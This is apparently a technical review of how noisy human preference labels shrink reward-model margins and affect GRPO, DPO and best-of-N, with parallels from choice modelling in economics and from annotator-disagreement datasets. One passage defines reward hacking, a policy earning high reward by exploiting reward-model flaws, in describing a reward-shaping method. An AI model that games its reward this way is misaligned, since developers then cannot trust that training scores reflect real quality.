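Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-reward response, whether its reward is 2 or 0.5 above the next best. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can drop the penalty when a program checks the answers, because the check stays accurate however far the policy moves. Even without the penalty, training stops after a limited number of steps, so the speed of learning still matters.

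Policy-gradient methods adjust a model's parameters in the direction that raises its average reward. Take a prompt with two possible responses, and let p be the current probability of the better one. The gradient with respect to the log-odds of that response is

p · (1 − p) · reward margin.

The hidden error's learned margin is a quarter of the typo's, so its gradient is a quarter as large at any given p. If training adjusts these log-odds directly, in very small steps, the hidden-error prompt takes four times as long to reach any given probability. A higher learning rate would speed up both prompts by the same factor.

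Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a more general result about reward variance, which is the variance of the rewards of the responses that a policy samples for a prompt. It equals half the average squared margin between two random samples, so dividing every margin on a prompt by 4 divides its reward variance by 16. They show that the time needed to raise average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

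(average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3).

A 16-fold drop in that average raises this lower limit by a factor of 2.5. The limit holds even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly, and it applies to the true reward as well as the learned one.

The theorem uses an average over prompts, so it doesn't imply that one prompt with low reward variance slows training on all the others. An earlier result, which the proof builds on, shows that the gradient of a single prompt's average reward shrinks towards zero as its reward variance does. The policy may still improve on a low-variance prompt through training on similar ones.

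To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models and treated scores from another, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Five of the reward models ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly but had reward variances between 0.31 and 0.63. A sixth ranked every pair correctly, but the researchers had shrunk the margins between its rewards until its variance was 0.11. Training with this perfectly accurate model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones.

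After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses. Accuracy mattered more in longer training, when the true reward levelled off sooner under imperfect reward models and sometimes fell.

The correlations come from a few reward models, and the researchers first put all the rewards on a common scale. The experiments therefore support the link between small margins and slow learning, but they don't compare noisy and clear prompts under one reward model.

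### GRPO cancels the scale and enlarges near-ties

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method common in training models to reason. For each prompt it samples a group of responses and turns their rewards into advantages, which determine how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each response:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

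If noise divides every margin on a prompt by q(x), the numerator and denominator of each advantage both shrink by a factor of q(x), so the advantages stay the same. When a group has only two responses, the advantages depend only on the sign of the margin, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. All three pairs in the worked example therefore get advantages of +1 and −1.

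GRPO gives every prompt the same spread of rewards, whether the real differences between its responses are large or trivial, so it doesn't recover the true margins. The hidden error now correctly counts as much as the obvious one, but so does the typo, which should count less.

The division also enlarges differences that are pure error. If two equally good responses get rewards of 1.00 and 1.01, their advantages are again −1 and +1. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as true quality plus random error. When the error is large relative to real differences in quality, GRPO scales the error up until it looks like a real difference.

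Policy training is especially error-prone on prompts with noisy annotations, because annotator noise shrinks the learned margins but not the reward model's own scoring errors. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The worse response then scores higher 12% of the time at a learned margin of 0.5, but almost never at a margin of 2. With two responses per group, the division turns each of these mistakes into a full-size update in the wrong direction, whereas most would otherwise produce small updates.

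*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related limit on how precisely GRPO can estimate a prompt's update from a few samples. All else being equal, the minimum mean squared error of the estimate is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance. Dividing the margins by 4 divides the variance by 16, which makes this minimum 16 times as large.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* also tested GRPO without the division, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a Bradley–Terry reward model. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, rose from 48.7% to 52.6%. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, though the margins of error overlap. The division made little difference in mathematics, where rewards were right-or-wrong and had no random error. These results fit the analysis, but they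 combine all prompts, so they don't show whether the gains came from the noisy ones.

Liu and colleagues object to the division even when the rewards are perfectly reliable. If a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the standard deviation is smallest on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Dividing by it gives those questions extra weight, which they call a question-level difficulty bias. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out the weight for large groups. Each unit of improvement in a success rate p counts in proportion to

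1 / √( p · (1 − p) ),

which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and 10 at 1% or 99%.

Liu and colleagues' alternative, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. It also removes the division by response length, which had penalized long wrong answers less than short ones. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems, Dr. GRPO kept response length from growing out of control and made incorrect answers much shorter. Because the comparison removed both divisions at once, and the length results are probably due to the second, it provides little evidence about the effect of the standard deviation alone.

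Leaving out the standard deviation causes a problem for rewards learned from people that doesn't arise when a program checks the answers. Dr. GRPO uses the margins at their learned size, so prompts with noisy judgements again have too little influence. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch has the same drawback, because a shared divisor leaves the typo's margin four times as large as the hidden error's. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) compares this divisor with the usual one and notes that only the usual one adapts to each prompt.

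Dividing by each group's standard deviation can change what the policy eventually learns as well as how fast it learns. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events with a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. The rule works only if the gains from a correct forecast and the losses from a wrong one keep their relative sizes. With the division, the forecasts became too extreme and their scores worsened, although the model picked the right outcome about as often as without it.

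### Choosing the best of N

Best-of-N selection doesn't change the language model. The model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest reward. A prompt's noise scale has no effect on which response is selected, because multiplying all the rewards for a prompt by the same positive number doesn't change their order. For example, the correct answer ranks above the specialist's error whether the margin is 0.5 or 2.

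Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the average quality of the chosen response as

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · uᴺ⁻¹ du.

Here u is a response's rank by reward among all the responses the model might write to the prompt, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and Q(u) is the average true quality at that rank. The formula uses only ranks, so any transformation of the rewards that keeps their order gives the same result. As N grows, the highest ranks get more of the weight. With 64 responses, the chosen one comes from the top 1% nearly half the time.

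Errors in how the reward model ranks responses still matter. In the example with shared feature weights, the reward model scored a friendly but wrong answer above a correct but curt one, so best-of-N would choose the wrong answer too. A subtler problem arises when scores are noisier for some responses to a prompt than for others.

Suppose half the responses are good, with a true quality of 1, and half are bad, with a true quality of 0. The scoring errors have a standard deviation of 1 for good responses and 3 for bad ones. A good response outscores a bad one 62% of the time, so the reward model looks useful. But among 64 responses, about 32 of each kind, the highest score is typically around 3 for the good ones and 6 for the bad ones. Best-of-N would then usually choose a bad response, whereas a random choice would be good half the time.

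Gui and colleagues prove this for normally distributed errors whose size depends on true quality. As N grows, the quality of the chosen response approaches the level at which scores are noisiest. If that level is below average, best-of-N eventually does worse than choosing at random. An extremely high score is better evidence of a large error than of high quality, because its probability depends much more on the spread of the errors than on the response's quality.

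In the simulations, performance kept improving up to N = 512 in all six settings where better responses had noisier scores. It eventually declined in four of the six settings where worse responses had noisier scores, and in the most severe case it fell below that of random choice. In one of those four settings, the scores still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

Such failures were rare with real reward models. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five tasks with checkable answers. In six combinations, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average. With InternLM2-7B, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct 17 percentage points less often than one chosen at random. The data don't show whether uneven noise caused these failures or the reward models gave higher scores for some feature of incorrect programs.

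### Bounded rewards and win rates

Some developers transform rewards before training to stop a policy from chasing extreme scores. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, subtract the reward of a reference response to the same prompt and apply the logistic function:

new reward = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, reference) ).

The new reward is the Bradley–Terry probability that the response beats the reference, so it lies between 0 and 1. This compresses large margins far more than small ones. If the worse response in each pair is the reference, margins of 2 and 8 become 0.38 and 0.50, and the ratio between them falls from 4 to about 1.3. Margins of 0.5 and 2 become 0.12 and 0.38, and their ratio falls only from 4 to about 3.

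The transformation therefore helps little with the hidden error. It shrinks all the rewards, so developers would need a smaller β to get the same amount of training. With β at 0.1, the better response reaches 98% for the typo, the same as before, and 77% for the hidden error, up from 73%.

Fu and colleagues designed the method to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy earns high rewards by exploiting flaws in the reward model. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the model trained with their method had a length-adjusted win rate of 71% against its starting model, compared with 0.1% for a model trained on the original rewards.

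Bounding the rewards isn't enough by itself, since clipping them to within one standard deviation of their running average gave a win rate of 0%. The logistic transformation made less difference under GRPO, which has no critic to destabilise. None of these tests varied the annotators' noise.

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) uses a transformation that does remove the prompt's scale. It replaces each response's reward with a win rate, the share of the starting model's responses to the same prompt that score lower, counting ties as half. This win rate depends only on the order of the rewards. If the starting model is equally likely to give either of two responses, the better one scores 0.75 and the worse one 0.25, whatever the learned margin. At β = 0.5, the trained model then gives the better response 73% of the time for the obvious error, the hidden error and the typo.

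In their experiments, training on these win rates worked about as well as the best existing methods, and better on some tasks. A further transformation for models that would later use best-of-N selection raised win rates by up to 3–8%. But win rates give trivial differences as much weight as serious ones, as GRPO does with two responses. The typo and the obvious error both have a margin of 2, so no transformation of the learned rewards alone can separate them.

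The table assumes that noise divides every margin on a prompt by q(x) and leaves the order of the responses correct.

| Method | Does the prompt's noise scale matter? | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | Yes | The effective penalty is β·q(x) |
| DPO | Yes | The effective penalty is also β·q(x), and there is no separate reward to rescale |
| Policy gradient without a KL penalty | Yes, for speed | Noisy prompts have weaker gradients |
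| GRPO with each prompt's own standard deviation | No | Near-ties and scoring errors grow to full size |
| Dr. GRPO, or a standard deviation shared by the batch | Yes | Margins keep their learned proportions between prompts |
| Best of N | No | Responses with noisier scores can win too often |
| Logistic function of the reward minus a reference | Yes, but less for large margins | Small margins stay almost in proportion |
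| Win rate against the starting model's responses | No | Trivial and serious differences count equally |

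## Choice experiments in economics and the social sciences

Economists, market researchers and sociologists encountered unequal noise long before anyone trained a reward model, because they use the same logistic rule to study people's choices. In a choice experiment, people choose between options such as apartments, each with a short list of attributes such as rent and size. A logit model, the standard regression for such data, gives each attribute a weight. The learned weight is the true weight divided by the noise scale, as it was for correctness and tone in the two-feature reward model.

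### A test for unequal noise

Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Use of Multinomial Logit Models*, showed that two groups can have different learned weights simply because one group chooses less consistently. More noise shrinks all of a group's weights by the same factor, whereas a difference in taste usually changes their proportions. Their test uses this distinction to tell the two apart. Sawtooth Software, a survey software company, lists the steps in its textbook chapter *Statistical Testing*.

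Suppose two groups of 100 people each compare two pairs of phones. The phones in one pair differ only in battery life, and those in the other only in screen quality.

| | Chose the longer battery life | Chose the better screen | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 88 | 73 | 1.99 and 0.99 |
| Group 2 | 75 | 60 | 1.10 and 0.41 |

Group 2 seems to care roughly half as much about either feature. To check whether noise could explain this, the test fits four models and compares their log-likelihoods. A log-likelihood is the sum of the log probabilities a model assigns to people's actual choices, so a value closer to zero means a better fit.

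1. A model for group 1 alone has a log-likelihood of −95.02.
2. A model for group 2 alone has −123.53, which brings the total for separate models to −218.55.
3. A model with one set of weights for everybody has −223.31.
4. A model with one set of weights, but with all of group 2's weights multiplied by a single factor, has −218.69. The best factor is 0.52.

We first compare the separate models with the model that includes the factor. Twice the difference in log-likelihood is 0.3. The separate models have only one more free parameter, so this value would have to reach 3.8 to be significant at the 5% level. (Sawtooth Software counts more degrees of freedom, which would raise the threshold to 7.8.) We therefore have no evidence that the groups' tastes differ. We then compare the models with and without the factor. Twice the difference in log-likelihood is now 9.2, well above 3.8, so a single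 factor explains the gap between the groups. Group 2's noise scale is about 1.9 times group 1's (1/0.52).

If the first comparison had been significant, the test would have stopped there. The test can show that tastes differ, or that noise differs when tastes appear to be the same, but not both. In *Preferred Attributes of Care Pathways for Obstructive Sleep Apnoea*, for example, the test rejected equal weights for diagnosed patients and people at high risk of the disorder, so it couldn't show whether one group also chose more noisily. The test also can't rule out that group 2 really cares half as much about phones.

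Some researchers estimate noise and tastes together by assuming that one weight is the same in both groups. *Public preferences regarding data linkage for research* compared people in Scotland and Sweden this way, assuming both gave equal weight to the purpose of the research. The researchers picked that attribute because its learned weights didn't differ significantly in a model that ignored noise. This is somewhat circular, because if Swedes chose twice as noisily, an attribute with equal learned weights would matter twice as much to them, and assuming it mattered equally would hide the difference in noise.

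### Publications and promotions

Sociologists met the problem when they compared groups. In *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, Allison (1999) used data on 301 male and 177 female biochemists who had been assistant professors at American universities. He predicted each person's chance of promotion in a given year from their publications, the prestige of their department and a few other variables. Each additional article raised a man's odds of promotion by about 8% and a woman's by about 4%. The difference was statistically significant, and universities appeared to reward men about twice as much for each article.

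But all the other weights were smaller for women too, which is what more noise would produce, meaning more influence from factors that affect promotion but aren't in the model. Allison thought there might be more noise for women, whose careers varied more in that period. Unlike in ordinary linear regression, leaving out such factors shrinks the learned weights even if those factors are uncorrelated with the variables in the model.

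Allison then fitted a model in which every variable had the same true effect for both sexes but the noise could differ. The estimated noise scale for women was about 1.35 times that for men. Letting all the effects differ as well didn't improve the fit significantly (p = 0.13). When he let only the effect of publications differ, the weight on each article was 0.072 for men and 0.041 for women, a gap that was no longer significant. The gap is still large, so the correction removes the evidence of unequal rewards but doesn't show that the rewards were equal.

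Allison acknowledged that his correction can misattribute real differences to noise. If every true effect were 40% smaller for women, his method would attribute the whole difference to noise, however large the sample. Comparing the learned weights directly, without the correction, can get the direction of a difference wrong. If the true effects were twice as large for women and the noise three times as large, women's learned weights would be two-thirds of men's, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the effects were smaller for women. *Confounded Coefficients* warns management researchers that comparing learned weights can show differences between groups that don't exist or hide real ones.

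Allison recommended his method for routine use. Williams (2009), in *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models to Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, replied that it can have serious problems and shouldn't be used routinely. He preferred a broader family of models in which researchers choose the variables that affect the noise. These models are more flexible, but their results still depend on which variables researchers allow to affect the noise and which the outcome.

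In *Group comparisons in logit and probit using predicted probabilities* (2009), J. Scott Long proposed avoiding the problem by comparing predicted probabilities, such as the chances of promotion for a man and a woman with ten articles each. These probabilities depend only on standardised quantities that can be estimated from the data, so researchers don't have to separate effects from noise. The method works well for studying who gets promoted, but it doesn't help with reward models, because their predicted votes may be perfectly accurate while the reward margins behind them are still too small on noisy prompts.

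Allison also noted that men's weights were not systematically larger in an earlier analysis of the same scientists, which had used many more variables. Some of what looked like noise was information that the smaller model lacked. Similarly, when a prompt is ambiguous, annotators' different readings count as noise only because the reward model has no information about which reading each annotator had in mind.

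### Harder choices

The studies so far compare groups of people, whereas prompt-dependent noise varies between questions. The closest parallel is research on whether people choose less consistently when a choice is complicated. Swait and Adamowicz (1999), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, tested this on ten datasets. Four recorded real decisions, including yogurt purchases and how people in São Paulo travelled to work. The other six came from surveys in which people chose between hypothetical options such as orange juices, apartments and moose-hunting sites.

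They measured complexity by entropy, which is highest when a model predicts that all the options are equally likely to be chosen:

H = −Σ Pᵢ · ln Pᵢ,

where Pᵢ is the predicted share of people who choose option i. With three options, the entropy is 1.10 if each gets a third of the choices and 0.39 if one gets 90% and the others 5% each. Swait and Adamowicz then let the noise scale depend on entropy through a curve that could rise and fall:

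q = exp( −θ₁H − θ₂H² ).

The data determined θ₁ and θ₂. If both were zero, complexity would have no effect.

Complexity had a significant effect in eight of the ten datasets, but more complexity did not always mean more noise. In four of the eight (São Paulo commuting, courier services, apartments and orange juice), noise rose with complexity and then fell. At the peak of the fitted curves, the noise scale was 1.2 to 2.4 times its value for a choice with an obvious winner. For orange juice, the noise scale at an entropy of 1.25 was only about a quarter of its level at 0.75. In the other four datasets, noise fell as complexity increased. One of the two datasets without a significant effect, on canoeing sites, was a weak test because its choices were all similarly complex.

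Swait and Adamowicz had predicted the rise and fall. People find an obvious choice easy, and they make more mistakes when they have to trade one attribute against another. But when the options are almost equally good, there is little difference to misjudge. Swait and Adamowicz also considered that people may try harder when a choice is difficult. The data can't separate these explanations, and some of the apparent noise might be differences in taste, since the model used the same tastes for everyone.

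Entropy is also difficult to use in reward models because, when people choose between only two options, it depends entirely on the margin between them. A noise scale based on entropy therefore only changes the curve that turns margins into votes. It couldn't represent annotators disagreeing more about a confusing question than a clear one when the answers to each differ equally in quality.

Shubatt and Yang (2024) instead explain difficulty by the options' attributes. In their model, two options are easier to compare if they are similar feature by feature, and if one is close to being at least as good as the other in every respect. This fits the earlier example of two responses that are identical except for a typo. The difference in quality is tiny, but almost everyone notices which response is better because there is nothing to trade off against the typo. A correct but curt answer is much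 harder to compare with a friendly one that contains an error.

On this theory, noise depends on the pair of responses as well as on the prompt, which is worse for a reward model than noise that depends only on the prompt. If q is the same for all responses to a prompt, their learned margins keep the right proportions. But if q differs between pairs, the margin between the first and third responses might not equal the sum of the margins from first to second and from second to third. A reward model can't then reproduce all three margins, because it gives each response a single number.

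Questions that are too easy cause a related problem in surveys. *Detecting dominancy and accounting for scale differences when using stated choice data* reports that choices with one clearly dominant option change the noise scale and can therefore bias the weights. It proposes a way to detect such questions automatically in a survey design.

Designers also have to decide how many options and attributes to show people. DeShazo and Fermo (2002), in *Designing choice sets for stated preference methods*, examined how complexity affects the consistency of choices, in research on nature reserves and tourism in Guatemala and Costa Rica. Chung, Boyer and Han (2011), in *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, let the noise scale depend on the number of options in each question and the number of questions. But Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest (2001), in *Complexity and Accuracy in Consumer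 Choice*, found that accuracy depended on the mix of options offered, not on the number of options or attributes.

More options can even help, because people are more likely to find one that suits them. In *The Effects of the Number of Alternatives in Choice Experiment Questions*, Weng, Morrison and colleagues offered people one, two or three alternatives to the current situation and found signs of both this benefit and the drawback of added complexity. The estimated monetary values of the alternatives didn't differ significantly with the number offered. Such a value is usually an attribute's weight divided by the weight on price, so any noise scale the two weights share cancels out.

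The experiment in *Alleviating the Constant Stochastic Variance Assumption in Decision Research* suggests that noise in people's choices differs between brands and may be larger when they choose for the future.

### Can a model separate noise from taste?

By the late 2000s, many researchers were using mixed logit models, in which each person has their own weights. These models usually assume that the weights follow a normal distribution across the population. Critics, including Louviere, argued that much of the estimated variation in weights came from differences in noise, because some people choose more consistently than others even when they care about the same things in the same proportions.

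Fiebig and colleagues (2010) combined both ideas in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*. With their scale converted to q, the learned weights of person n are

wₙ = w / qₙ + γ · dₙ + (1 − γ) · dₙ / qₙ.

Here w is the average taste, dₙ is how far the person's taste departs from it, and qₙ is their noise scale. The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines whether noise also shrinks dₙ. At γ = 0 noise shrinks both w and dₙ, and at γ = 1 it shrinks only w. If everyone has the same noise scale, the formula becomes the ordinary mixed logit. If everyone has the same tastes, only the noise varies.

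A model with varying noise beat the mixed logit on all ten datasets tested, by two standard criteria that reward a good fit and penalise extra parameters. It also better described people at the extremes, such as those who almost always chose by a single attribute and those who seemed to choose nearly at random.

Hess and Rose (2012) argued, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, that the generalised model's better fit doesn't show that it has measured noise. Like votes on responses, a person's choices reveal only their weights divided by their noise scale, however many questions they answer. The mixed logit and the generalised model both describe how the learned weights vary across people, but they allow that variation to take different shapes. On their view, the generalised model fits better because its shape is more flexible.

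This objection is convincing. In the ten datasets, people's weights do tend to be large together or small together, more than a typical mixed logit allows. But someone whose weights are all large may be choosing carefully or may care a lot, and the better fit is equally compatible with both explanations.

Background information about people can make one explanation more plausible. *Extending the Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* lets the noise depend on the chooser's characteristics, and finds that people who call themselves experts choose with less noise. This may be because expertise improves judgement, but experts may also care more about the product. The method needs more data than choice experiments typically collect. Liu, Lu and Sun borrowed the varying-noise part of Fiebig and colleagues' model for their reward model, which includes annotator expertise.

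### Response times

How long people take to choose could provide information that their votes don't. People tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options seem about equal. Inferring which option a person truly prefers from votes alone requires an assumption about the shape of the noise. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) proved that response times can remove the need for this assumption, as long as larger differences in value lead to faster decisions.

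A model from psychology, the drift-diffusion model, shows how times could also reveal the size of a preference. In this model, a person gathers evidence about two options until the balance reaches +a, when they choose the first, or −a, when they choose the second. The evidence moves towards the better option at an average speed v, with random fluctuations along the way. If a share p of decisions favour the better option, the average final balance is a · (2p − 1). It must also equal the average speed multiplied by the average decision time. Therefore

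v / a = (2p − 1) / average decision time.

This formula doesn't include the size of the random fluctuations. Suppose 62% of people choose the better response on each of two prompts, but they take 10 seconds on the first and 40 seconds on the second. A reward model would learn a margin of 0.5 for both. The formula gives a speed of 0.024 for the first and 0.006 for the second, so the preference is four times as strong on the first prompt. The noise is also greater on that prompt, which is why the same share of people choose the better response on both.

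Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the relation between response time and preference strength for preference learning in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*. In simulations based on three real datasets, combining choices with response times found the best option faster than using choices alone. Response times were most useful when preferences were strong. When almost everyone votes the same way, it is hard to tell a large margin from a very large one by votes alone, but decisions still get faster as the margin grows.

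It is harder to see how this would work for annotators who compare long responses, because much of their time goes into reading, and that time has to be subtracted first. The formula also measures speed relative to a, the amount of evidence a person wants before deciding. If annotators want twice as much evidence for medical questions, the formula gives half the true speed for those questions. Swait and Adamowicz considered using decision time to measure mental effort but rejected it as a weak proxy.

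A more basic limitation is that v measures how quickly a difference becomes apparent to the annotator. If only a specialist would notice a serious error, other annotators would gather hardly any evidence about it however long they looked, so the estimated preference would be small. An obvious typo would produce fast, confident votes and a large estimated preference. Using response times would therefore lead to the same mistake as in the worked example. They might be more useful for identifying disputes about values, where people who disagree should each decide quickly, but annotators who don't understand a question may also guess quickly.

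### From phones to prompts

The most useful idea for reward models is probably the shared weight that Allison and the Scottish–Swedish study relied on. In the two-feature example, the reward model learned a weight of 0.5 for correctness from hard technical questions and 1 for tone from everyday ones, although correctness actually mattered four times as much as tone. Developers could add pairs of answers to the hard questions that differ only in tone. The model would learn a tone weight of 0.125 from these pairs (the true weight of 0.5 divided by a noise scale of 4), an eighth of the weight it learned from everyday questions. If tone matters equally on both kinds of question, the hard ones must be eight times as noisy. Multiplying the learned weight for correctness by 8 gives 4, which restores the true ratio of 4 to 1.

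With a weight of 0.125, only 53% of annotators prefer the friendlier answer, so reducing the standard error to a quarter of that weight would take about 4,100 votes. The correction also depends heavily on the assumption. If people care only half as much about tone when they ask a technical question, the method would estimate the noise to be 16 times as large, and the corrected weight for correctness would be twice what it should be.

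Economists can often use price as the shared attribute because it gives every choice a common unit. Comparisons between chatbot responses don't include a price, so developers would have to add a drawback that matters equally on every prompt, such as a longer wait for one of the answers.

Choice experiments are also much simpler than preference data. The options in Swait and Adamowicz's ten datasets had between 2 and 15 attributes, and the researchers chose which to include. Liu, Shi and Sun list language models that represent a text with 768 numbers (the smallest GPT-2) to 12,288 numbers (GPT-3). A reward model learns what these numbers mean during training, and nobody can simply hold the one for "tone" constant. Developers would instead have to write pairs of responses that differ in only one respect, which is easier for spelling than for correctness.

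The other big difference between these surveys and preference data is repetition. In most of the surveys, each person answered 8 or 16 questions about the same kind of product, so researchers could see how consistent that person was. In preference data, most prompts appear with a single pair of responses and a handful of votes at most. With four votes on a pair, a three-to-one split is quite likely whether the true share is 60% or 90%, so researchers have to predict the noise on a prompt from similar prompts. Swait and Adamowicz could do something similar with a two-parameter curve. A neural network that predicts noise from the text of a prompt is far more flexible, and it can just as easily learn which prompts have smaller differences in quality between responses instead of which have more noise.

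## Studies of where annotators disagree

Researchers can see which prompts divide people only if several people judge the same pair of responses. Public preference datasets used to have one annotator per pair or include only a combined label, so disagreements weren't visible. Zhang and colleagues published the individual votes behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with help from the datasets' creators.

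### Everyday requests

MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of responses and HelpSteer2 about 12,000, mostly to requests that people had sent to chatbots. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair and said whether one response was significantly better than the other, slightly better, or tied with it. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four had a graduate degree in a relevant subject and the other two were ordinary crowdworkers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators gave each response a separate score from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues converted each annotator's two scores into a preference, which they counted as slight if the scores differed by 1 and significant if they differed by 2 or more.

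Annotators had diverging preferences on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, far below the 0.89 for the cleaned HelpSteer3 data.

Many of these disagreements were strong. On 74 of the 500 MultiPref pairs (15%) that Zhang and colleagues set aside for testing, some annotators found one response significantly better while others found the opposite one significantly better. The same happened on 69 of 576 test pairs (12%) in HelpSteer2. A small difference in quality can't easily explain such strong opinions on both sides.

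The rates of 39% and 24% partly reflect how many people voted on each pair. Suppose 90% of people prefer the better response in every pair. Two annotators then disagree on 18% of pairs, but a group of four has at least one dissenter on 34%. Every pair here is equally noisy, so a high overall rate of disagreement doesn't show that noise varies between prompts. We need to know what people disagreed about to show that.

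### Ten reasons for disagreement

Zhang and colleagues group the reasons for disagreement into ten categories, which they based on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. The percentages below are shares of diverging pairs, and they add up to about 160% because one pair can have several reasons.

| Reason | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
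| Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | Pretending to be a PostgreSQL server | 20% | 22% |
| Taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | The wrong algorithm in the number-theory answer | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | Ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
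| The model's abilities | Attempting a garbled sum or calling it impossible | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | Two replies that reject a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |

To check the categories, three of the researchers independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. Kappa was 0.59 and 0.58 when two labellers counted as agreeing only if they gave exactly the same set of reasons. A measure that gives partial credit for overlapping sets was 0.68 and 0.62. This is reasonable agreement for a subjective task, but differences of a few percentage points between categories don't mean much.

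Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from people's individual preferences. Their category closest to the hidden error in the worked example is errors, which play a part in 14% of diverging pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, or 5–6% of all pairs in both datasets. The true share of pairs with a hidden error could be higher, because this count leaves out errors that nobody noticed. HelpSteer2 also had few programming questions. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) filtered out prompts containing code because their annotators lacked the expertise to judge the answers.

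The categories also raise a problem for the noise scale q(x), which depends only on the prompt. An underspecified request is unclear whatever the responses are, but people can disagree about length only if one response is longer than the other. The question about necklaces might have caused no disagreement if both answers had been short. Length and format are among the most common reasons for disagreement in both datasets, so much of the disagreement depends on the pair of responses as well as the prompt.

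MultiPref could be used to test directly whether disagreement depends mainly on the prompt, because it has 10,461 pairs for 5,323 different prompts, or about two per prompt. If disagreement does depend mainly on the prompt, annotators who split over one pair should usually split over the other pair for that prompt.

### How cleaning raises agreement

Developers often remove disagreement from the data before training. In HelpSteer2, the weighted kappa for helpfulness scores was only 0.465 in the first round of annotation. It rose to 0.706 after Wang et al. and their contractor clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three closest judgements of each response. They then dropped about 10% of the samples because annotators' scores still differed by more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.791. In total, they excluded about half of the annotations.

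Some of this improvement is probably real, because the new guidelines gave annotators common rules, such as how to rate helpfulness when a request is unclear. But keeping only the judgements closest to each other raises agreement even if the annotators are guessing. If five people choose A or B by tossing a coin, at least three always make the same choice, and keeping only those three makes the agreement look unanimous.

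Wang and colleagues used similar filters for HelpSteer3, so its agreement figures don't show which subjects are hard to judge. They report weighted kappas of 0.896 for general requests, 0.894 for science and mathematics, 0.897 for programming and 0.857 for requests in other languages. NVIDIA, which released the dataset, says it contains votes from at most three annotators per pair.

Even the strength of the remaining preferences may depend on the contractor. Scale AI's annotators judged the general, science and programming pairs, and their combined judgements cluster around "better" for one response or the other. Another company, Translated, supplied the annotators for the pairs in other languages, and their combined judgements cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the prompts in other languages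 were easier and the responses more alike.

### The held-out annotator test

Khorasani and colleagues ran their held-out annotator test on this cleaned data, counting a vote only if the other annotators all favoured the same response. The table groups the votes by how strongly the other annotators preferred that response, on a scale where 1 means "slightly better" and 3 means "much better".

| Average strength of the other judgements | Held-out votes | Share that agreed |
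|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

These figures overstate agreement because of how the test counts votes. It holds out each of the three annotators in turn and counts the held-out vote only if the other two agree. A unanimous pair therefore adds three matches, while a pair split two to one adds a single mismatch, from the dissenter. The totals imply that 2,349 pairs were unanimous and 118 were split, so split pairs made up 4.8% of all pairs, but mismatches were only 1.6% of the counted votes.

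Requiring the other annotators to agree also selects for easier pairs. Suppose everyone agrees on half the pairs and votes at random on the other half. Two annotators would then agree on 75% of the pairs, which include all of the easy ones and half of the hard ones. If the test used only those pairs, a third annotator would agree with the first two 83% of the time.

The filter had the largest effect, since it kept split pairs only if all three annotators had a slight preference. All 118 mismatches are therefore in the weakest group, and the 100% rates in the other two follow from the filter. Khorasani and colleagues warn that these rates don't imply universal agreement in HelpSteer3.

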